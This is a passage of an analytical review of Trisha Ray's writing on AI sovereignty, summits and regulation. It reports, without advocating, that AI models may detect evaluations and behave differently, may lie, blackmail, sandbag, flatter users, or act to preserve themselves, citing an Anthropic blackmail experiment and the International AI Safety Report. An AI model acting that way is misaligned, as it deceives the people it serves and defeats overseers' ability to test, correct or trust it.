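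The UAE has 414 megawatts of data-centre capacity. In 2025 it agreed with the US government and American companies to build a one-gigawatt cluster, as part of a plan for five gigawatts. Water for cooling is scarce, and the International Energy Agency estimates that Gulf states may have to double their generating capacity to support AI. Iran threatened the UAE's AI infrastructure during the war that began in February 2026.

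The UAE's total is 17.3 out of 25 in the PDF and 17.5 on the web page. The metrics in the PDF produce 17.3, so that is probably correct. Either total makes the UAE an "advanced AI power", the second-highest of five bands.

The weighting is a bigger problem than the discrepancy. Ray and colleagues wrote that every pillar had three metrics, but strategic vision has only two. Since all pillars count equally, each vision metric affects the total more than any other metric does. The top mark for a long-term vision adds 2.5 points, three times as much as the mark for energy and water. The five-point scale also has only general descriptions, which do not explain how a set of rankings becomes a 3.5. The scores are useful for finding strengths and weaknesses within the UAE, but a small difference between two countries' totals would mean little.

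The framework measures readiness to develop and use AI, not sovereignty. For example, American partnerships raise the UAE's industrial capacity score but also increase its dependence on Washington.

Ray and colleagues recommended that the UAE protect its data centres against attack and invest in others outside the region. They also wanted public consultation on AI rules, enforceable transparency standards, and a single licensing system for data centres with limits on water and power use. They thought other countries could copy parts of the Emirati approach, such as a strong coordinating body, but few could match the UAE's public investment.

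Google paid for the report, and the UAE embassy funds other work at the GeoTech Center. The Atlantic Council requires donors to accept its control over its conclusions, and the report criticises the UAE's oversight and ethics rules. The Emirati ambassador to Washington still welcomed it, thanking Google and the Council and saying the report's praise "may understate the case" (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*).

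### The India report

*India's AI playbook* (Ray, July 2026) assessed India against a framework for AI talent instead of the five pillars, so the two countries' results are not directly comparable. Ray found that India had moved from passively adopting AI to investing in its own language models. India's strategy focuses on using AI in education, healthcare, energy, agriculture and financial services. The country has the world's largest pool of English speakers trained in STEM, and government courses, universities and companies are teaching AI skills.

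The main weakness is the emigration of skilled workers to richer Western countries, though recent policies aim to retain and attract talent. Ray also saw a risk to India's information technology industry, which has helped many Indians improve their lives since it boomed in the 1990s. AI could disrupt this if workers lack the skills to use it, or if companies cannot absorb those who do have them.

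Figures from other sources support this mixed picture. India has more workers who list AI skills on their profiles than any other country, but also sends the most AI researchers abroad, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026), an article on Stanford's AI Index. The skills on these profiles are self-reported, so they don't measure ability. India's Press Information Bureau, citing the 2025 edition of the index, reported annual growth of about 33% in AI hiring, the fastest in the world. It also said the government was supporting 500 doctoral researchers and 5,000 postgraduates.

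A February 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper was less positive. It listed talent, along with data and research, as one of three gaps India urgently had to fill to lead in AI. The two assessments are compatible if India has many people who can apply AI but too few who can advance it.

*How India’s AI talent playbook can provide a blueprint for aspiring AI powers*, which Ray wrote for the Atlantic Council, grew out of a panel she moderated in January 2026. One speaker, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, estimated that there were about ten thousand elite AI researchers, mostly in the United States and China, and saw more opportunity for emerging powers in applied work. The article identifies a shortage of product managers and specialists who can connect AI tools to an organisation's needs. Ray proposed AI tools for students, an index of how widely industry and public services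 use AI, better connectivity and security training, and early adoption by governments.

The Indian embassy in Washington was a partner in the January event and supported the report. Its connection is closer than that of the UAE embassy, which funded other projects, so the outside figures are more useful as a check.

### Shorter articles

In July 2025 Ray wrote for the Atlantic Council about the risk that the United States would spend billions on unneeded data centres, leaving taxpayers with the bill. She proposed a non-regulatory scheme to help federal and state governments understand the risks together.

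In a February 2026 Atlantic Council article, Ray, Keyzom Ngodup Massally of the UN Development Programme and Shalini Kapoor of India's EkStep Foundation wrote about moving AI from pilot projects to wide use. They called for open, affordable and reliable infrastructure and for partnerships that build trust.

In her April 2026 Atlantic Council article, *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, Ray discussed Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to compete with China on AI supply chains. She credited the coalition with choosing members for what they could contribute and with covering minerals, energy, chips and networks together. She proposed a fund for processing minerals in the countries that mine them, an agreement to let skilled workers move between members, and common standards. Thirty-five nations had signed a joint statement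 by July, according to *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* by Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché.

### Work credited to "Atlantic Council experts"

Ray's author page at DFRLab also lists several publications under the collective byline "Atlantic Council experts", including an August 2025 comparison of the American and Chinese AI action plans and a set of predictions for 2026.

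The most prominent of these reports is the one the Atlantic Council's Commission on AI published in June 2026, which DFRLab describes as a roadmap for strengthening AI capacity within the United States. The Atlantic Council (2025) launched the commission the previous November to work on innovation, supply chains, energy, government use of AI, talent and alliances. Its members included executives from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and four members of Congress were honorary co-chairs. The launch announcement does not name Ray. Her author page lists the report, which suggests that she contributed, but the collective byline does not show which parts were hers.

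## Articles and panels on AI safety and regulation

Ray has written and spoken about AI safety throughout her time in Washington, usually in response to a summit or a government announcement. Her main subjects are cooperation between countries, India's approach to safety, the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the limits of self-regulation by AI companies.

### Rival powers and the Bletchley summit

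In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China, the European Union and the United States signed the summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Hall and Ray (2023) asked whether such rivals could work together on the risks of AI.

Hall and Ray took the declaration as a sign that governments with very different politics feared harm from AI and accepted that no country could deal with it alone. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. Hall and Ray thought China had to be there because it influenced AI development and its technology was widely used outside Western democracies.

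Britain and the United States went further and agreed to share safety standards. Hall and Ray wanted the two countries' cybersecurity agencies to join that work, because AI safety is a matter of national security as well as engineering.

Hall and Ray criticized who attended the summit and what was discussed there. Eight low- and middle-income countries took part, including India, Brazil and Kenya, but most of the research institutions came from Europe and the United States, and large technology companies funded many of those institutions. Participants from outside government learned of their invitations a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average. Hall and Ray suggested that later summits could combine open discussions with closed government talks, as the UN climate conferences do.

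They also thought the agenda gave too much room to existential and catastrophic risk, partly because American technology companies had so much influence on the debate. They still wanted the companies involved, since rules are unlikely to work without them. They worried that the summit had neglected harms that were already happening, such as election disinformation and copyright infringement, and suggested that 27 countries might find it easier to agree on vague, distant risks than on divisive problems at home.

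Their answer to the question in the title is therefore a cautious yes. Rival powers can agree on a text, but signing a declaration requires little of a government. If agreement was easiest where the subject was least specific, Bletchley is weak evidence that China and the United States would accept limits on their own AI programmes.

### Safety at India's AI Impact Summit

Summits in Seoul and Paris followed. In February 2025, Ray wrote for the Atlantic Council that the Paris meeting reflected a growing consensus that AI should bring both innovation and shared prosperity. She also argued that a summit's success depends on its host's commitment, resources and priorities.

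India was the next host, and named its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Ray previewed the summit in a November 2025 article for the Atlantic Council and was sympathetic to its emphasis on impact. Developing countries cannot outspend the leading AI powers, and a senior Indian official had called AI probably their last opportunity to become rich before their populations age. India wanted governments to help create AI, not only buy and regulate it, and to concentrate on fields such as healthcare, farming and education.

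India also favoured what Ray called a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build regulation into a system's design instead of treating compliance as a separate task. Her example was the "consent manager", a type of institution India had proposed to let people control who can use their data.

Ray objected to the place of safety in this plan. The organisers had listed "Safe and Trusted AI" as one of seven themes, which they called chakras, but Ray argued that the other six depended on it. She also pointed out that the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research groups with separate tasks, was missing from the agenda. India was supporting thirteen safety projects, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology, Jodhpur, on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the effect of incorrect or harmful training data without retraining the whole model.

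To show why safety matters even for a modest, useful application, Ray imagined an AI system that advises smallholder farmers on pests and on which crops to plant. Its developers train it to be accurate on average, so it may fail in unusual weather. They also set it to minimise error, which is not the same as minimising harm when the forecast is uncertain. A farmer who hears that the rains might come late can plant two crops to spread the risk, but one who hears a confident, wrong forecast may rely on a single crop for the whole season. Ray argued that the confident error could do that farmer more serious harm than a tentative forecast that turned out to be right.

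The example works because it needs no speculation about future AI, and because the loss falls on the person the system is supposed to help. It also suggests a practical remedy, which is to test systems on extreme cases and make them express uncertainty.

Ray's other argument was about models that behave differently when tested. She quoted an October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which described research suggesting that AI systems may detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. Dangerous models could then pass a government's safety tests. Ray attributed this to models' tendencies to preserve their goals and themselves. The passage she quoted does not go that far, and a model could recognise a test and respond to it without any drive to survive. The danger to national testing is the same either way. Better crop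 forecasts would not reduce it, so the article uses "safety" for two problems that need different solutions.

### The case that the summit took safety seriously

Ray wrote three months before the summit. Afterwards, some participants objected to the view that India had left safety behind. Singh and Ravindran (2026) disputed it in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a Carnegie India podcast from June, though they were answering Western press coverage, not Ray. Nidhi Singh is a researcher at Carnegie India. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI.

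Ravindran defended the broader theme. He argued that in countries where AI could improve basic healthcare and schooling, it would be wrong to start the conversation with a tiny probability of human extinction. He said governments should encourage people to use AI and work out safeguards as they do. He estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with safety and related matters, but he counted access and cross-border collaboration among them, so the share devoted to safety itself could be much smaller.

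The working group's results are better evidence:

- The Trusted AI Commons is a planned collection of tests, benchmarks and advice for countries with little money or data. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea. The project did not receive enough money to develop new tools, and in June its organisers had still not announced the repository.
- A guidance note, which 22 countries endorsed, lists the issues that a national AI policy should cover. Ravindran said almost none of them would have supported it if it had told them what to do.

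At the summit, companies also voluntarily committed to publishing figures on how people use their models, though two refused to sign. Ravindran counted this as safety work because governments need such data to anticipate job losses.

These results counter the charge that the summit ignored safety, but Ray wanted developers to treat safety as a design principle. Nothing Ravindran described requires them to do so. He also had an interest in defending his own group's work.

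Ravindran made one admission that supports Ray. He said that since the summit, AI models had unexpectedly become able to find and exploit software flaws on their own, and that India had to rely on foreign models for this because it had concentrated on other uses of AI. He thought Indian institutions should quickly use the available models to find and repair flaws in their own software. The two differ more on research priorities. Asked whether the next dollar should go to alignment, interpretability or governance, Ravindran chose governance, while Ray has put unusual weight on the two technical fields.

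### The Carnegie Council panel on AGI

Ray gave her fullest spoken account of AI safety on a panel in New York. Carnegie Council published the transcript, *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI*, on 25 November 2025. She spoke alongside Michael Breen, head of strategic initiatives at the AI company Anthropic, and Jimena Viveros, who had served on the UN's AI advisory body. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University moderated.

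Ray said that AGI was within reach. She said that five years earlier people had put it 30 years away, and that the estimate was now three to five years, or between late 2028 and late 2030. She said "we all agree" on this but did not name a forecast. Fournier-Tombs later offered a definition from a 2025 paper led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, under which AGI should match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

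Breen was more cautious. When Ray recommended *AI 2027*, a scenario about competition between the United States and China after both achieve AGI, he compared it to a thriller and said that nobody knew exactly how events would go. He also thought the label "AGI" could obscure more than it explained. He expected large advances in one field after another rather than a single day when AGI arrived, and already saw models that matched the best humans at some tasks but were "stunningly incompetent" at others. If he is right, observers might still disagree after 2030 about whether Ray's prediction had come true.

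Agreement on the timeline was not as wide as Ray suggested. In June 2026, Ravindran said that AI was not ready to act independently in a job and that he was unsure it would be in his lifetime. Hendrycks's definition is based on cognitive abilities rather than independent work, so the two predictions do not directly contradict each other. Ravindran still called the pace of progress "mind-bogglingly fast".

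Ray said that people increasingly called the American AI effort "Manhattan Project 2.0". She found the comparison fitting because the original project, which built the atomic bomb, won support from Americans who wrongly believed that Nazi Germany was close to a bomb of its own. Fear of a rival had thus produced a destructive weapon. Ray saw a similar race between the United States and China, and another in OpenAI's early rivalry with the AI company DeepMind. She added that AGI, and any superintelligence after it, could be at least as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

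The analogy is a good warning about motives but less useful as a guide to policy, because American fears about Germany were mistaken and Ray offered no evidence that fears about China are mistaken too. Her view of extreme risk also seems to have changed. In 2023 she and Hall complained that such risks were drawing attention away from present harms, but two years later she put them near the centre of her argument.

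The moderator asked Ray about the fit between AI and a society's goals, which she distinguished from alignment as a field of safety research. She mentioned Anthropic's constitutional AI, which is meant to make a model helpful, harmless and honest, but said that human values remain very hard to encode. She added that language models could already lie, blackmail people, recognise when they are being tested and deliberately perform below their ability, and that AGI would make each of these problems worse.

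Breen did not dispute the examples, but he explained that the blackmail case came from an experiment. Anthropic had tested whether a model would resort to blackmail, then published the result. The case is therefore evidence that a model can behave this way, but not that it often does so in ordinary use. Breen argued that other researchers can help correct such behaviour only if companies disclose it.

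Ray then applied the problem to states. There might be two sovereign AGIs, or twenty, each with its own level of alignment, biases and worldview. They would create separate echo chambers and interact with one another, which would affect how countries deal with each other. One government's AGI might not do what its makers intended, a problem that safety research addresses. Several AGIs might also do exactly what their makers intended and still clash because their makers disagree, and addressing that also requires diplomacy.

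Ray's main message was that safety and interpretability are "not optional but essential" to sovereign AI that protects the national interest. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, so that people do not have to rely on the model's own explanation. Ray's point fills a gap in her April 2025 definition of sovereign AI, because a state that owns a model it does not understand is independent of foreign suppliers but does not control the model.

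Asked what the US government could do to promote ethical AI, Ray proposed that the Department of Defense set basic ethical requirements for the AI products it buys, which would not need a new law covering the whole industry. Her 2018 paper on autonomous weapons also addressed military accountability. She did not specify the requirements. Viveros wanted them to cover responsibility, security and legality as well, and Breen suggested that government could act as a third party judging which models are safe.

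Ray recommended that diplomats learn how AI works, question its answers and use more than one model, so that they do not run every decision through a single system. When an audience member asked about chatbots that imitate people, she pointed to researchers such as Bengio, who are working on AI that provides information without emotional support.

### The Joint Commitment and self-regulation

Ray's next major article on regulation was a response to an agreement between AI companies and the White House. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord on the safety of the most advanced models. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to:

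- monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are
- give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems
- let outside evaluators assess them
- have an independent committee of the board review internal reports on these controls

The push for the accord followed a series of security incidents, especially a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's AI agents. President Trump opposed federal legislation, and Congress had not agreed on any. He called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also reported that the accord left room for later federal legislation.

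Three days after the signing, Ray published *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) with the Atlantic Council. She argued that the accord would work only if binding enforcement or federal oversight supported the companies' voluntary efforts. Enforcement would penalize a company for breaking its promises, while oversight would let a public body check whether it had kept them. A company could hide failures from a regulator that lacked access, and could ignore a regulator that had access but could not impose penalties.

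In the terms of Ray's 2019 brief on AI norms, the Joint Commitment is an ethical norm rather than a legal one, regardless of the moral force the president gave it.

Other think tanks were divided on how much the accord achieved. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objected that the companies could still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Enforcement alone would not solve this problem, because a company that writes its own obligations can make them easy to meet. Londono (2026) was more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considered the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

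Ray's position falls between the two, because she treated self-regulation as something government could make effective. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, took the position closest to hers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he argued that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government and others.

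Nguyen was writing about the Super Intelligence Force, a task force the White House launched a few days after the accord. On 3 December its chairs and the company leaders set deadlines for four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Stan reported January dates for control standards and board reviews in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

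The deadlines partly address Ray's concern, since outsiders can now see whether the companies act on time and a government body is tracking their progress. But the accord is not binding, and the companies will hire the auditors who assess them. A court could still penalise a company for a safety failure. Duball reported that OpenAI already faced a class action over the Hugging Face hack.

### AI agents and human judgment

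In *AI agents promise a life free from friction*, published by the Atlantic Council on 16 November 2026, Ray turned from companies to users. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for a person instead of only answering questions. Ray warned that AI systems can create a false sense of certainty when they give fluent answers without indicating how uncertain those answers are or how they were reached. She suggested that the convenience of agents could weaken human judgment.

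The farmer with the wrong forecast faced the same problem a year earlier, but in that example it was mostly up to the developers to fix it, by training the system to express doubt. Agents add a further difficulty for users because they may act on a doubtful answer before anyone can question it. Ray's advice to diplomats to compare several models would help with research, but it is less practical for someone who delegated a task to save time.

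Ravindran had raised a related concern in June, when he called people's emotional dependence on AI a neglected risk. He described a study in which people who had been rude to someone online were less likely to apologise after discussing the dispute with an AI model, because the model's answers supported their side. Like misplaced certainty, such agreement makes an answer easy to accept and so discourages people from thinking again.

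### Other talks and commentary

Ray has spoken publicly since her years in Delhi, when she appeared on the April 2021 Carnegie Council podcast and gave the Analytics India Magazine interview. Her latest event with a known date is the January 2026 panel on Indian AI talent. Forum 2000 and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation also have her biography on their sites, but a biography alone does not establish when she spoke there or on what subject.

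Her DFRLab author page also lists a July 2025 commentary, published under a collective byline, on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and its likely effects on the technology industry, energy policy and global AI governance.
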